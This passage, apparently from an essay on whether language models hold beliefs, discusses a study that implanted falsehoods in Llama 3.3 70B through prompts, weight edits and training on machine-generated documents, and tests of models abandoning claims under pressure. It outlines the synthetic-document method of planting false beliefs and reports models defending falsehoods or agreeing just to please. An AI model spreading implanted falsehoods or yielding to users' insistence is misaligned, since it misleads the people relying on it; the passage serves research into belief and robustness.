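In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) tried to implant 24 falsehoods of four kinds in Llama 3.3 70B by giving it many fabricated reasons to believe them. They measured how deeply the model came to believe the falsehoods, and in most tests they tried to implant only one at a time.

| Kind of falsehood | Example |
|---|---|
| Event after the model's training data ends | Indonesia withdrew its application to join BRICS in January 2025 |
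| Plausible event before that date | The golfer Dustin Johnson rejected a move to LIV Golf in 2022 |
| Subtle technical error | Roman concrete repairs itself by absorbing methane from the air |
| Obvious error | Gravity follows an inverse cube law |

They compared three methods. The first was a persuasive instruction in the prompt, much like an entry in a belief box. The second was direct editing of the weights. For the third, they wrote a description of a world in which the falsehood was true, used a language model to produce textbooks, news articles and papers from that world, and trained the model on 40,000 of these documents mixed with 40,000 ordinary web pages. The description helps with the Space Needle problem because it can also cover what else is different in that world. If gravity follows another law, it can specify whether a year is still the same length.

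Slocum and colleagues first measured generality, meaning whether a model used a falsehood in related tasks. One falsehood was that cakes bake at 450°F, when the usual temperature is 350°F. They asked the model to write code for a smart oven, describe safety rules for a commercial bakery and estimate a bakery's maintenance budget. A second model judged which temperature each answer fitted. Models that had received the prompt or the documents generally used the falsehood, though less so when the error was obvious, while models with edited weights mostly did not.

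The second measure was robustness. The researchers told the model that its training had included something false and that it should answer from common sense. They also asked it to find the errors in a passage that contained the falsehood, and had Claude 4 Sonnet argue against the falsehood for four turns. Models that had only received a prompt often gave the falsehood up. Models trained on the documents mostly kept it, and some tried to persuade Claude of it. Longer reasoning made almost no difference in a similar test with Qwen3-32B. Models held obvious falsehoods less firmly. A model trained to accept the inverse cube law used it to solve physics problems, but could identify it as false when asked to criticise a passage that stated it.

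For the third measure, Slocum and colleagues trained probes on ordinary true and false statements. After the model was prompted with a falsehood or trained on documents that asserted it, the probes usually classified the falsehood as true and the real fact as false, except when the falsehood was most obviously wrong. But the prompted model abandoned many of these falsehoods as soon as someone challenged them, so a model may not maintain a statement under pressure even if a probe classifies it as true.

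A stricter test used a smaller Llama model with 20 implanted falsehoods and 20 implanted truths. The researchers trained probes to separate true from false on all the topics except one, then tested them on that one. The probes still detected most of the falsehoods, but they missed all those about events after the training data ended and three of the five about earlier events. Detecting a falsehood does not prove that the model disbelieved it, because the artificial documents contained more expressions of surprise than ordinary web pages, and the probes may have responded to that difference.

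Slocum and colleagues count resistance to Claude's arguments as a sign of deep belief, but a stubborn assistant would resist them too. Nor is the resistance clearly a fault, since the model was trained on 40,000 documents supporting one side and Claude was the only source arguing for the other. A better test would give the cake model stronger evidence, such as records from an oven in which every cake baked at 450°F came out burnt, and check whether it changed the recipe.

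The failures are better evidence about responsiveness to reasons. The same training that easily produced a false belief about a golfer produced only an unstable one about gravity. The law of gravity is connected to much else that the model has learned, and those connections seem to have made the false belief unstable. The philosopher W. V. Quine thought human beliefs behave in roughly this way, in that we can revise any of them but give up the central ones last.

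### Comparing models with people

This may be compatible with the conversations in which models gave up the claim that the Earth is round within eight turns. Sokol and colleagues began each run in a fresh conversation, and each time the model started by rejecting the false claim. A conversation could change one instance's position, but the model kept the tendency, acquired in training, to say that the Earth is round. The two experiments used different models, so the comparison is only suggestive, but it fits the view that an instance can lose a belief while the model goes on producing new instances that have it.

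People also invent excuses to protect beliefs they should give up, and agree with friends to keep the peace. We still say they have beliefs, so occasional stubbornness or flattery doesn't show that a model has none. Stronger evidence against a model having beliefs would be that the last person to speak could always reverse its answer, on any subject and for any reason. The implanted facts that survived Claude's arguments are evidence that this isn't the case, at least for those models and subjects. The moral views that GPT-5 changed in more than half of its debates are much weaker candidates for belief.

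Most of these models are now old, and the weaknesses may not be permanent. Some models released only months after the first group resisted the appeals to friendship that had worked on earlier ones. Sokol and colleagues point out that training might have taught the newer models to resist familiar kinds of pressure without making them any better at resisting new ones. Researchers could test this with challenges that nobody has used before, together with good evidence that the model ought to accept.

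She should also watch what the model does after it gives in. If the driver says "it's open" five times and the assistant agrees, but it still sends the next van by the ring road, its agreement was probably only politeness. If it sends the van over the bridge, the driver's insistence has changed what it acts on without giving it any reason to think the bridge is open.
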